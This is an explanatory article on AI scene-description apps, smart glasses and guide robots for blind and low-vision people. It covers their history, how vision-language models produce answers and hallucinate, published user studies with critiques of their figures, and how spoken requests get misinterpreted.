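# On-demand scene description for blind people: how robots and apps describe surroundings, and how reliable their follow-up answers are

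## What on-demand scene description is and how it developed

On-demand scene description is a service for blind and low-vision people. The user points a camera at the surroundings, asks what is there, and hears a spoken answer from a phone app, a pair of glasses or a guide robot (a wheeled or legged robot that leads a blind person, usually by a handle). "On-demand" means that the user asks for the description, whereas devices such as obstacle alarms speak unprompted. Most current systems also take follow-up questions about what they have just described.

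Suppose a blind traveller walks into an unfamiliar hotel lobby, holds up her phone and asks an app for a description. The first description, which the app gives before she asks about anything specific, mentions a reception desk with two people behind it, some armchairs, a glass wall and a large plant. She then asks where the lift is, and the app replies that the lift doors are on the right, past the desk. This answer matters much more than the first description because she will use it to decide where to walk. Mistaking a sculpture for a plant would not affect her, but mistaking the doors of a service corridor for the lift would leave her lost.

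### What a cane and a guide dog leave out

The traveller already gets about with a long white cane. She sweeps it from side to side, and the tip touches the ground a step or two ahead, so she detects steps, walls, chair legs and the change from carpet to tile shortly before her feet get there. The cane misses objects that hang at chest or head height with nothing beneath them, and anything beyond its length.

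A guide dog steers its handler round obstacles and stops at kerbs and stairs. Some dogs learn to find a door, an empty seat or a lift on command. The handler still has to know the route and give directions. A good dog may also lead her so smoothly round a pile of suitcases that she never learns it was there, whereas a cane user would have found it when the cane hit it.

Hearing and memory fill in part of the rest. Someone with good training in orientation and mobility (the skills of knowing where one is and travelling safely without sight) may find the desk by the voices and the lift by its chime. But a quiet lobby has few such clues. A description can add information that neither a cane nor a dog conveys, such as the words on a sign, which of three doors is the lift, and how the room is laid out beyond arm's length.

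Scene description adds much less about whether the next step is safe, partly because speech takes time. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence lasts four seconds, in which a person walking at a little over one metre a second covers between four and five metres. Many blind people listen to synthetic speech much faster than that, but a cane user still feels a step the moment the cane touches it. Speech also competes with the sounds blind people use to navigate. Guide Dogs' *Google Gemini features for users with a vision impairment*, a page from the British charity, illustrates one way around this with a user named Peter, who listens to a scene description through bone-conducting headphones, which leave the ears open.

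### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Nearly all of these services use a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. The process from the traveller's camera to the spoken reply has four steps.

First, software turns the picture into numbers. It resizes the photo and cuts it into a grid of small squares, and a neural network converts each square into a long list of numbers, called a token, that captures something of what the square shows and how it relates to its neighbours. For example, LLaVA-1.5, an openly published research model from 2023, shrinks every picture to 336 pixels a side and cuts it into squares of 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 tokens. A phone photo 4,032 pixels wide is shrunk to a twelfth of its width, so a lift sign 120 pixels wide in the original ends up 10 pixels wide. Newer models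 keep far more detail, often by cutting a large picture into several tiles and processing each one, but they all have some limit on how much they can keep.

Next, the software joins the picture tokens to text tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the same numerical form. The text includes the user's question and instructions that the app's maker wrote in advance, perhaps that the listener is blind and that the reply should be brief. The user never hears these instructions. For a follow-up question, the text also includes the conversation so far, so the model can connect "the desk" in the new question with the desk in its first description.

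Then the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, either the likeliest or one drawn from among the likely ones. It adds that token to the sequence and the calculation runs again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If *c* stands for the picture, the instructions and the conversation together, the probability of a whole answer made of the words *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on is

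P(answer | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *c*, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

where each factor is the probability of one word given everything before it. Last of all, a speech synthesiser reads the text aloud.

One consequence of this design is that the model can always produce an answer, even when the picture doesn't contain one. The probabilities at each step add up to one, so there is always some next word. "I can't see a lift from here" is one possible continuation, and it comes out only if training has made it more probable than the alternatives. Hotel lobbies in photographs and in prose usually have a lift, often near the desk, so a model can produce a fluent sentence about lift doors on the right when no lift is in the frame. Researchers call a statement that nothing in the picture supports a hallucination, and to the listener it sounds just like a true one. Follow-up questions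 can make the problem worse, because the first description becomes part of *c* and the second answer is then based partly on the imaginary lift.

The other consequence is that a vision-language model has to estimate distance from an ordinary photograph, which records the direction from which light reached the lens but not how far it travelled. An object's height in the picture is proportional to its real height divided by its distance from the camera, so a two-metre door ten metres away and a one-metre cupboard door five metres away appear the same size. The model has learned roughly how tall doors are, and it can also use the floor and furniture as clues, much as a sighted person does when looking at a photo. When the app states that the lift is "about five metres ahead", it is giving an estimate of this kind. Some phones have depth sensors that measure distance, but an app has to pass those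 readings to the model separately because the picture does not contain them.

### From human answerers to conversational apps

The people who built the first services of this kind did without a model altogether. In 2010 Jeffrey Bigham and colleagues presented VizWiz, an iPhone app that let a blind user take a photo, speak a question and send both to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers typed answers and the phone read them out. Replies could take a minute or two, even though the team's software recruited workers ahead of time to shorten the wait. That is bearable for a tin of soup and awkward in a lobby. (The users' photos and questions later became a research dataset.)

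Video calls removed most of the delay between question and answer. Be My Eyes, a Danish app launched in 2015, connects blind callers for free with sighted volunteers, who look through the caller's phone camera and talk to them. Aira, a Californian company founded around the same time, does this with trained, paid staff called visual interpreters. Researchers call both services remote sighted assistance. In the lobby, a human helper can ask the traveller to turn left a little, notice that she has stopped, and guess that a person with a suitcase probably wants the desk or the lift. But Aira costs money, and not everybody wants another person present for every task.

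Automatic description came into wide use with Seeing AI, which Microsoft released in 2017. The app read printed text aloud, recognised products from their barcodes and, in an experimental mode, produced a one-sentence caption of a scene. The captions were short, vague and often wrong, and users could not ask questions about them. The traveller in her lobby would get only a caption such as "a group of people standing in a room".

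In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, a model that accepted pictures as well as text. Be My Eyes used it to build Be My AI, which reached a broad public later that year. The user takes a photo, hears a description of several sentences and can then ask as many questions about it as they like. This was the main change from captioning, which offered a single sentence that might not contain the fact the user wanted. However, *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives lengthy answers instead of the specific information the user needs.

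Other companies also started with image descriptions and added follow-up questions later. Google added AI-written image descriptions to TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones. A year later, it announced in *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* that users could also ask questions about the images.

Scene description then moved from photos to live video. MacRumors (2025) reported that in May 2025 Google brought camera sharing to Gemini Live, the voice mode of its Gemini assistant, on both iPhones and Android phones. If the lift is behind the traveller, live video lets her turn round and ask again, whereas follow-up questions about a photo are limited to what the camera captured.

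Google built the feature for everybody and asked Aira to help adapt it for blind users. The two companies announced their partnership at Google's developer conference that same month, according to *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025), an article in the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* describes the resulting prototype, a "Visual Interpreter" that reacts as the camera view moves. Google DeepMind offered it to testers only with live, professional human oversight. According to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*, testers could ask for a human interpreter at any point in a session.

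Human interpreters described scenes over the phone for a decade, and at least some of that work has gone into training the AI systems that now do some of the describing. Through a programme named Build AI, Aira asked customers to let it share recordings of some of their calls with an outside AI company, so that models could learn from how interpreters handle real requests. Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch* reported that the programme was open in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but that data privacy rules kept it out of the United Kingdom.

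### Phones and glasses in late 2026

The most prominent new product of the autumn is Guided Vision, a mode of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision users. Google previewed it in September and launched it on October 1 for phones with Android 9 or later. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, lists the mode's intended uses, including reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud, matching the colours of clothes and describing an unfamiliar room. Users can ask follow-up questions, and when the camera points the wrong way, Guided Vision tells them to pan right, tilt down or step back. These spoken instructions address an old difficulty, since someone who cannot see the screen cannot easily tell what is in the frame.

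According to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), which summarises Google's launch post, Aira contributed tens of thousands of hours of interpreted data and more than 1,000 of its testers tried the model. Google also cites tests with blind and low-vision communities in countries including India, Brazil and Indonesia. These figures don't measure how often the model's answers are right.

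In the September preview, *September Android Drop*, Kay (2026) added a footnote about the feature: "Don't use it for navigation or obstacle detection." Google does advertise the feature for getting an overview of an unfamiliar room. But a traveller who asks where the lift is in a hotel lobby probably wants to walk to it, which is navigation in the ordinary sense. The sensible reading is that the description may help her decide which way to set off, while she relies on her cane or dog for every step.

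Apple's counterpart on iPhones is Live Recognition, a feature of its screen reader, VoiceOver. InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026), a Ukrainian report, repeats a comparison of the two from the technology site The Verge.

Most of these products send pictures to a company's servers, which takes time and requires an internet connection. Envision (2026), which makes an app for blind users, announced in April that its scene description and follow-up questions can now run on the phone itself with Gemma 4, a Google model small enough to run there. The feature works without an internet connection, and the pictures can stay on the device. Envision says this improves speed, privacy and reliability, by which it means that the feature still responds when the signal drops. The announcement gives no figures on whether the smaller model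 describes scenes as accurately as a large one on a server.

Glasses free the hand that a phone would take up, which helps because a blind person on the move usually already has one hand on a cane or a guide dog's harness. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera in the frame and answer by voice. Meta's *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision* describes three relevant functions: a setting named Detailed Responses for fuller descriptions, a continuous conversation named Live AI that needs no wake phrase before each question, and hands-free calls to Be My Eyes volunteers in 21 markets. The page's marketing is bolder than Google's footnote, with the heading "Confidence in every step" and a promise that the glasses help people navigate.

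Price is less of a barrier than it was for earlier specialist devices. Meta sells its glasses from $299, and in August 2026 it announced in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) that it would give 15,000 pairs, with training, to Vision Ireland, the country's sight loss charity. Meta says that is enough for every blind and visually impaired adult the charity supports. Brian Manning of Vision Ireland said in the announcement that he no longer waits for somebody to read him a letter or tell him what is in the fridge, and can do it "on impulse". Companies naturally quote satisfied users in their announcements, but his point about waiting is specific and believable, and it applies even when a human helper would have given a better answer.

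Small developers build on the same hardware. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) profiles Mark Morad, a blind 20-year-old from Cairo who taught himself to code from YouTube tutorials. His app, ScribeMe, runs on phones and Meta glasses and answers questions about live video. It supports 20 languages, including Arabic, which Morad had found missing from every competing tool. The basic app is free, and extra features cost $20 a month.

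Human helpers still describe scenes alongside AI. Aira's own AI service now works through Meta's glasses as well as phones, and Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reported that the company expects to lower its prices because AI costs less than staff. Aira has no plans to replace its few hundred interpreters. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, gave the example that working out how many stairs are left on a staircase was still too difficult for the AI in May 2026.

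## How guide robots describe their surroundings

A phone app can tell the traveller in the hotel lobby that the lift is on the right, but she still needs her cane or dog to get there. A guide robot can lead her there while she holds its handle. It carries its own cameras, so she doesn't have to aim one, and often a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to walls and obstacles.

Guide robots generally use separate software for steering and for describing their surroundings. The steering software turns sensor readings into movements several times a second, while the describing software takes several seconds to turn pictures into sentences. A robot that never bumps into anything may still describe a room badly, so a good steering test result is not evidence that its descriptions are good.

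### Separate programs for describing and answering

DRAGON is a wheeled robot that a team at the University of Illinois built in 2023, when general-purpose vision-language models were just becoming available. It uses a chain of specialised programs, each of which handles one part of a request (Liu, Hasan and colleagues, 2024, *DRAGON*).

The user holds a T-shaped handle and talks through a wireless headset. A speech recogniser turns her words into text, and a classifier sorts the text into 12 types of request. These include "Describe", for a description of the surroundings, and "Ask", for questions about them. Other types cover going to an object, pausing and changing speed. The classifier labels chatter and background noise "Unknown", and the robot ignores them. The team trained the classifier on 1,092 sentences, including typical recognition errors, so a user can still get to the kitchen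 sink if the recogniser turns "sink" into "think".

A "Describe" request starts an object detector, which draws a box around each thing it recognises in the camera picture and labels it with a class name, such as "chair", and a confidence score. The software removes duplicate and low-scoring boxes, then keeps the three classes with the largest average box size. The user then hears a list such as "2 chairs, 1 person, and 1 table".

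Keeping three classes makes the description short, but the size of a box depends on an object's distance as well as its size. A chair half a metre away fills more of the picture than a lift door across the lobby, so the traveller could easily hear about armchairs, a table and a plant but not the lift. The list also leaves out where the objects are.

An "Ask" request goes to a different program, a visual question answering model, which answers questions about a picture in words. Liu and colleagues tuned it on 10,252 examples, each consisting of a picture from the robot's camera, a question and an answer. They collected their own examples because blind and sighted people ask different questions about the same picture, but wrote the questions themselves. The model receives only the current picture and question, so if a user hears "2 chairs" and asks what colour they are, it has no record of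 what "they" refers to.

DRAGON's method for finding a destination is more elaborate. While the robot maps the building, an operator presses a key at each place of interest, which saves a photo and the robot's position. Later, when a user names a destination, a model called CLIP converts her words into a list of numbers, *t*, and each saved photo into another list, *v*. The software then calculates how closely each pair matches:

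similarity = (*t* · *v*) / (|*t*| × |*v*|)

The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction, which means the words fit the picture. The robot drives to the position stored with the best-scoring photo. It compares meanings rather than exact words, so "sofa", "couch" and even the mishearing "coach" all lead to the same place.

The robot settles the destination in conversation before it moves, because some photo always gets the highest score, even when the request is vague. If the user asks for the kitchen, the robot asks which object she wants there. If she asks for a chair and the map has several, it asks whether she means a dining chair, an office chair or a sofa. It then repeats the destination and waits for her to confirm. In the test, the recogniser got only about 70% of 312 utterances right, but those errors had little effect on where the robot went because users could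 reject a wrong destination before setting off.

The test participants were five blindfolded university students with normal or corrected sight. Each travelled three routes twice, once with CLIP choosing the landmark and once with an ordinary object detector choosing it. CLIP picked the right place in all 15 of its trials, and the detector did so in 7 of 15.

The descriptions did much worse. Liu and colleagues report that 45.45% were entirely correct and that 75.76% named only objects that were there, sometimes with the wrong count. They say there were 15 descriptions, but 15 can't produce those percentages. A total of 33 would, if 15 were entirely correct and another 10 were wrong only in their counts. Either way, about a quarter of the descriptions named an object that wasn't there.

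The question-answering model did better, with 82% of 74 answers correct. It failed on questions that couldn't be answered from a single picture. It could only answer "far" or "close" when asked how far away a person was, and it listed things in front of the user when asked what was on her right.

Testing a robot on blindfolded sighted people can show whether its parts work together, but it is a poor way to find out whether blind people would want it. The students knew what kitchens and lounges usually look like, so they could picture a room from a list of three objects. They lacked an experienced blind traveller's practice in using a cane and listening, which could have made the robot seem more helpful or more alarming to them than it would to her. The experimenters also chose the destinations, so nobody needed an answer to decide where to go. Even so, the students gave DRAGON an average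 of only 6.07 out of 10 for making them aware of their surroundings, and they asked for more detail. Liu and colleagues call the test a pilot and leave trials with blind people to later work.

### One model and three levels of detail

Kuribayashi, Uehara and colleagues (2025), a team in Tokyo, did involve blind people from the start. Their robot, WanderGuide, looks like a suitcase on wheels and leads people around museums and shopping centres without a set destination or a ready-made map. It uses one vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to describe the surroundings and answer questions, tasks that DRAGON split between two programs.

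The first prototype did not take questions. Ten blind people followed it along a fixed route, five in a science museum and five on the restaurant floor of a shopping centre, while an experimenter steered it by remote control. The robot described the scene as a whole, then what was to the left, in front and to the right. It started a new description five to ten seconds after finishing the previous one.

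Seven of the ten participants enjoyed the robot's descriptions. One woman liked hearing about the colour of the walls and how a chef was preparing food, details she rarely got from her usual walking companions. But six found the descriptions too abstract. A 78-year-old guide dog user was disappointed that the robot never named the restaurants, because she needed the names to decide where to eat. Seven participants wanted to ask their own questions.

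Kuribayashi and colleagues sorted the participants into three groups. Four enjoyed everything they heard, three enjoyed it but wanted less of some kinds of information, and three wanted only what would help them choose where to go. These groups may not be fixed types of listener.

The team formed the last group from the three people who hadn't enjoyed the descriptions, and acknowledges that they might have felt differently if the robot had named the shops. The division into three groups is less well supported than the broader finding that people want different amounts of detail.

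The finished robot offers three levels of detail, and the user switches between them with buttons on the handle. A detailed description has three or four sentences and includes lighting, people and adjectives such as "futuristic". The default, called "balanced", has two or three sentences and covers only practical details such as signs and layout. A concise description has one or two sentences and includes only what the user needs to find a destination.

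The model receives the same pictures at every level, and only the written instructions differ. The instructions are to read out any visible text, give positions in numbers and describe only what is visible. They also include a promised tip for following the rules and a threatened fine for breaking them.

The model also revises its draft. It lists points for improvement and then writes a new version, which is the only one the user hears. Revising can fix a draft that is too long or leaves out the right-hand side. It is less likely to fix a misread sign, because the same model is working from the same pictures. Kuribayashi and colleagues accept that the extra writing makes the user wait longer.

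To ask a question, the user holds down the central button. The robot stops and she speaks to a phone attached to it. The model works out whether she has asked a question, chosen a direction or asked to go back to something she heard about earlier. If she asks to return to "the blue sofa", the software compares those words with the pictures and descriptions it saved along the way, much as DRAGON compares words with photos, and the robot drives to the best match. The robot therefore collects landmarks without an operator pressing a key at each one.

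Five other blind people tried this version on two floors of the museum after closing time. They had half an hour of training and then 20 minutes to explore each floor. Of their 110 spoken requests, 48 were commands to go somewhere, 41 were about a specific object and 21 were for a general description of the surroundings, even though the robot was already giving such descriptions regularly.

Four of the five participants spent less than 0.2% of their time on the concise level, and the fifth spent 15%. Two used the detailed level for about half the time. Another stayed on the balanced level almost throughout, but that was the default, so this doesn't necessarily show a preference. People with 20 minutes to explore a museum also have less reason to want short descriptions than someone looking for a specific place, such as the toilets.

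### Why WanderGuide could not name the exhibits

After the trial, the team checked all the model's output against the saved pictures. Of 164 descriptions, 117 had no errors, but only 21 of the 53 answers to users' questions had none. The most common fault in the descriptions was misread text, which affected 31 of them. The answers most often went wrong by mentioning objects or text that didn't exist, which happened in 15 of the 53 answers, compared with 11 of the 164 descriptions.

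Kuribayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to users asking for more detail than the descriptions contained, which led the model to attempt more complicated answers and make more mistakes. The questions were often harder, for example because they concerned the text on a panel, so the difference doesn't mean that asking about an object makes the model more likely to get it wrong. But people ask questions when the description has left out something they want to know, so the weakness affects the answers they care about most.

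Four of the five participants found the descriptions insufficient for exploring, mainly because they lacked specifics, particularly names. The prototype's cameras sat only 51 centimetres above the floor and took pictures of 640 by 360 pixels, so the team had added a sharper, wide-angle camera higher up for the second trial. Even with this camera, some pictures didn't contain the name of an exhibit, and in others the model failed to read it. Blur from the robot's movement may have made this worse.

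The team also asked 56 museum guides to rate a sample of 82 descriptions. The guides found them fairly natural and precise, with a median of 5 out of 7 for both, but less suitable for blind visitors on site. A guide would normally explain what an exhibit is about, and a better camera can't supply that information because much of it isn't visible.

Hu, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Group Tours for Blind People*, avoided this problem by giving a similar suitcase robot information about the exhibits in advance. They recorded where each exhibit stood in a science museum and wrote a short text about it, using tour scripts and the museum's website. When the user presses a button, the software finds the nearest exhibit within 20 metres in each of three directions (left, front and right) and sends their texts to GPT-4o along with three live pictures. One description mentions a theatre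 on the right about stem cell research and includes what its exhibitions invite visitors to think about. However, somebody has to prepare the map and keep it up to date, which WanderGuide was meant to avoid.

To help users on group tours, Hu and colleagues' robot also describes people. When the user presses a second button, the robot gives the tour guide's direction and distance, such as "at 10 o'clock" and three metres away. It locates the guide by radio, using a phone the guide carries. When the user holds the same button down for a second, the robot says how many people are nearby and how far away they are. It measures these distances with depth cameras rather than having a language model guess them from a photo. Eight blind visitors tried the robot on tours with sighted people, while an experimenter steered it.

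### How far the user walks before the description starts

WanderGuide's model took 5.78 seconds on average to produce a detailed description and 4.02 seconds to produce a concise one. If the user keeps walking, the distance she covers in that time is her speed multiplied by the delay:

- At 1 metre per second, the robot's top speed, she walks 5.78 metres before a detailed description starts and 4.02 metres before a concise one.
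- At 0.5 metres per second, its default speed, she walks 2.89 metres and 2.01 metres.

At the default speed, choosing the concise level means the user travels only 88 centimetres less between the robot taking its pictures and the description starting. The larger saving is in listening time. One description from the museum has 53 words in English translation, and 37 of them come before it gets to the right-hand side. At 150 words a minute, those 37 words take almost 15 seconds. The prototype's processing adds about 6 seconds on average, so a user moving at half a metre per second would be more than ten metres from where the robot took the pictures when she heard what was "on your right", and could well have passed it.

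Stopping for questions avoids this, because the user is still standing where the robot took the picture when she hears the answer. This is an advantage of descriptions on demand over a running commentary, although stopping every few metres to ask something slows the journey.

Steering has to be much faster than detailed description. *GuideNav* (Hwang, Giudice and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a guide robot should react within 100 milliseconds and keep up with a person walking at 1.4 metres per second, who covers 14 centimetres in that time. She would walk about eight metres while WanderGuide prepared a detailed description, which would come too late to warn her about a kerb. The four-legged robot in *GuideNav* repeats routes that a sighted operator has taught it, and has guided blind and low-vision people outdoors on routes including a round trip of 2.02 kilometres. That result doesn't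 show how well a robot can describe a route.

### Describing the route before setting off

A robot can also deal with the delay by giving some information before the walk begins. In *From Woofs to Words*, Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026) built a talking system for a four-legged robot by combining a language model with a route planner. The robot needs a map of the building with the rooms labelled.

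Suppose the user tells the robot that she is thirsty. The language model has a list of eight places it can go to, and picks out the kitchen and the water fountain as possibilities. For each of them, the planner works out the cheapest sequence of actions, such as approaching a door, opening it and going through. The cost of a route is

cost = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ + *k* × (number of doors to open)

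where each *d* is the length of one stretch of the route and *k* is a fixed penalty for opening a door. The language model puts the results into words. It might tell her that the kitchen is about three minutes away through one door, while the fountain is about one minute away with no doors, and ask which she prefers.

It makes sense to leave routes to a planner, which calculates them from the map, because language models are often bad at spatial reasoning. The software also checks the model's replies. If a reply is in the wrong format or doesn't contain a valid place, the user hears a stock sentence explaining that the robot can only help with nearby places it knows. The software doesn't check the other details, so the user could still hear a wrong number of minutes.

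Once the robot and the user set off, the robot announces where they are when it enters a new area or after a long silence. It might say they are in a long corridor and approaching an office door. It makes these announcements without being asked, and the language model's only command is to go to one of the eight places. The system is therefore good for choosing a destination, but it isn't designed for follow-up questions about who is in the corridor or what is on the wall.

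Seven legally blind people aged 40 to 68, two of whom had previously had guide dogs, tried the robot in an office building. The team excluded one of the seven from the analysis for not meeting the vision requirement. Each participant asked to go to a conference room and walked there three times. In one condition, the robot talked only to settle the destination. In another, it also described the surroundings on the way. In the full version, it described both the route and the surroundings. An expert operator controlled the robot's movements throughout, for safety.

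After each walk, the participants rated their agreement with six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Statement | Destination only | Surroundings | Route and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the robot is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot is more helpful than no aid | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| The robot is helpful compared with other aids | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
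| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I can communicate easily with the robot | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| I would prefer a guide dog for this task | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

The full version scored highest on usefulness, comparison with other aids and ease of communication. The differences are small, though, because there were six people and the rise in usefulness from 4.33 to 4.83 is three points in total across the group.

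Hayamizu and colleagues conclude that the robot received a lower safety rating than real guide dogs, but their questionnaire can't show that, because its safety statement didn't mention dogs and nobody rated a dog's safety. The lower rating, 3.83, was for the full version of the robot, compared with 4.00 for the same robot with less speech. That is a difference of one point in total across six people's ratings. An operator steered in every condition, so the ratings don't measure the robot's own steering.

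A bigger problem is that the team interprets the full version's higher score on the guide dog statement as a preference for the robot. The statement was "I prefer a guide dog to guide me instead of the robot", so a higher score means a stronger preference for the dog. Some participants may have misread it, but taken at face value, the scores mean that the version with the most speech made people slightly keener on a dog.

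The team also ran simulations in which GPT-4 played a blind user. Sixteen university students, again imagining that they were blind, had supplied examples of places and reasons for going there. The system identified the right destination in 94.8% of 77 conversations. In a separate test, mentioning the length of each route led the simulated user to choose nearer places, which cut the average distance from 73 to about 55 metres. The conversations grew from about 85 words to 116, but the total time fell from 277 seconds to 230.

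That saving depends heavily on the assumed walking speed of 0.3 metres per second, which is very slow. At 1 metre per second, the same distances and conversations would take about 107 seconds without the route information and 101 seconds with it, because the longer conversation would use up most of the time saved on the walk. Hearing about the doors might still be useful to someone carrying a bag in her other hand.

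### Guide robots in public in 2026

Several guide robots left the laboratory in 2026, most of them in China, which has about 17 million people with visual impairments but only about 400 working guide dogs. All of the robots talk or take commands, but published reports about them mostly cover navigation.

Xiaosu, a four-legged robot from a start-up in Suzhou, is the furthest along in public use. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), a December 3 report from the Chinese state news agency, it serves students at a special education school, and people across the city can book one of several dozen robots through an app. In the report's examples, the robot warns the user to walk around an obstacle and tells them to wait at a red light. One visually impaired user told the agency that they felt safe walking with it.

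In June, a reporter from Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) tried Xiaosu at the school. When the reporter asked for the lecture hall, the robot replied that it had planned a route and that there were steps five metres ahead (*走路稳 会说话 能绕障 机器导盲犬“小苏”来了*, 2026). The developers had loaded it with maps of campuses and shopping areas in Suzhou. They claim that it can locate itself to within 10 centimetres and tell pedestrians, vehicles and steps apart. Even if both claims are right, they are not evidence of how well it would answer a question about an unfamiliar room.

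科技日报's *“赛博导盲犬”上岗，视障人士出行更顺畅* (2026) describes a street trial of another robot, Xiaowen, in Chengdu. A blind woman, Wang, follows it along a familiar route to an underground station. It warns her of a step "five paces ahead", which may be easier to use than a distance in metres. The maker claims it also recognises traffic lights and can advise its user to stay at home in bad weather. Wang had taken part in many of the tests and gradually came to trust it.

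Amap, the mapping service of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, unveiled the guide robot Tutu in April. Xinhua reports that Tutu guided visually impaired participants through crowds at a robot half-marathon in Beijing, using live map data and responding to voice commands. This was a public demonstration, and Xinhua does not say how many errors the robot made or how often someone had to step in.

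Xiaoyuan is a guide robot that rolls on flat ground and climbs stairs on its legs. Shen and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first wheeled-legged guide robot, with 99% indoor obstacle avoidance rate*, report the maker's claim that it avoids at least 99% of obstacles indoors and 96% outdoors, but they don't report how many obstacles the company used or what counted as success. If the robot has a 96% chance of avoiding each obstacle, independent of the others, its chance of avoiding 50 in a row is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. A district of Hangzhou has opened roads, shopping areas and parks for trials. The robot has "voice interaction", but the article gives no accuracy figure for anything the robot tells its user.

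Milo is a research robot from the Mila AI institute in Montreal, with an open design that costs about $2,000 to build. The institute's press release, published on WebWire as *Milo, The First Fully Autonomous Robot Guide Dog*, says it "can navigate anywhere, anytime". *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes more limited tests of its steering program, three on a winding wooden bridge and three around a bin and a planter. The paper reports no trials with blind handlers.

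In those six runs, the handler never hit anything, whereas an older steering method led the handler into the bin or off the path every time. The robot itself had two collisions on the bridge that required somebody to intervene, and it touched the planter in two of three runs. The team gave up measuring how well it avoids pedestrians because the results varied too much between attempts. Milo can't cross streets, and its software assumes flat ground.

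Milo doesn't describe scenes yet either. Its user steers with buttons on the handle. Golemo and colleagues note that Milo's internal map, which shows obstacles and people from above, could be used to generate phrases such as "obstacle ahead in 2 meters at 10 o'clock". They list richer voice feedback as future work, with *From Woofs to Words* as the model to follow.

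## How a request is interpreted and why it is misunderstood

Suppose the traveller walks into a crowded waiting room, holds up her phone and asks, "Is there a chair?" She might mean one of three things. If she is deciding whether to wait here or in the corridor, "yes" is all she needs. If she wants to sit down, she needs to know where the chair is. Because the room is crowded, she may also be asking whether a seat is free, and "yes, two metres ahead" is a poor answer if somebody is sitting there.

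Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *PAVE*, using the example of a mug. Confirming that the mug is there is enough for someone who asks only whether it is, but someone who wants to fetch it needs to know where it is relative to her. The team rewrote the model answers to 4,762 questions about videos from blind and low-vision people's daily lives. Their rule was that an answer should contain everything the stated task requires and no more.

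The traveller hasn't stated a task. Her question is an underspecified request, one that fits several intents (things she might want to find out or do). Here the app could cover all three. "Yes, two metres ahead, and nobody is sitting on it" takes about four seconds to say. Covering every intent works badly for "What is in front of me?", which could be about obstacles, signs, people or the colour of the walls, because a full answer could last a minute.

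### Misheard words and wrong categories

A misheard word can change the question before the model receives it. If a user asks whether there is a chair nearby and the speech recogniser turns "chair" into "stair", the reply might be just "No", and the user will think there is nowhere to sit. "No, there are no stairs" would expose the mistake. Very short answers save time but make these errors harder to catch.

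*VoiceAlign* (2026), a paper on correcting text by voice, distinguishes between commands that the software fails to recognise, which users repeat, and commands that it mistakes for something else, which create new errors. In an older dictation study that it cites, users spent 66% of their time on corrections, but this is weak evidence about questions to a modern app. The distinction still applies to such questions, because a blind user knows at once when an app has failed to recognise her question but may not know when it has answered a different one.

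Some systems then sort the request into a type, as DRAGON did with its 12 categories. Li and colleagues use a much simpler rule based on the first word. If the request starts with "Where" or "How", their system tells the model to emphasise positions and the order of steps. For "What", it tells the model to emphasise factual detail, and for any other opening, to start with a decision, such as yes or no. The rule adds no delay because no second model has to run.

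This rule would misclassify some questions. It would group "What is on my left?" with questions of fact, although it concerns position, and "How much is this yoghurt?" with directions and procedures. "Is there a chair?" would count as a yes-or-no question even when the traveller wants to walk to the chair.

A wrong category may do little harm in this system, because it changes only the instructions sent to the model with the question. Li and colleagues report that their models were up to 4.30% more accurate than comparison models and used up to 50.8% fewer words. Those gains also come from the rewritten answers and extra training, so they don't measure how well the sorting works.

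Misinterpreting a request matters more when each category of request has its own program, since a program for reading text can't report whether a seat is free. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) describes an assistant for smart glasses whose most common errors were failures of perception and misunderstandings of intent. The misunderstandings included choosing the wrong tool and misinterpreting words such as "this" and "that".

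### Which object the user means

Words like "that" and "it" depend on something outside the sentence, such as a pointing finger or an earlier remark. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, use the example of someone telling a robot to "take that mug" when two mugs stand side by side. They define ambiguity by counting. If *I* is the picture and *u* is the request, then

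R(*u*, *I*) = all the objects in *I* that fit the words of *u*

The request is clear if R contains exactly one object and ambiguous if it contains more than one. This definition considers only which object the traveller means. In a room with one chair, "Is there a chair?" counts as clear, although the traveller could still mean three things by it.

A request can match several objects because its wording is vague, as in "take it", or because the scene contains several objects that fit a more precise wording, as in "take the mug". Cecchinato and colleagues tested whether five models could identify the ambiguous requests in a set of 480 Japanese requests, each paired with a picture from a robot's point of view. The best model, Qwen3-VL, identified 96.7% of the requests with an unclear pronoun but only 32.8% of those where several objects of the same kind were in view. It also correctly labelled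 94.4% of the clear requests, whereas two of the other models labelled almost every request ambiguous. Adding the earlier conversation helped models find the right object when the wording was vague, but helped much less when the objects looked alike.

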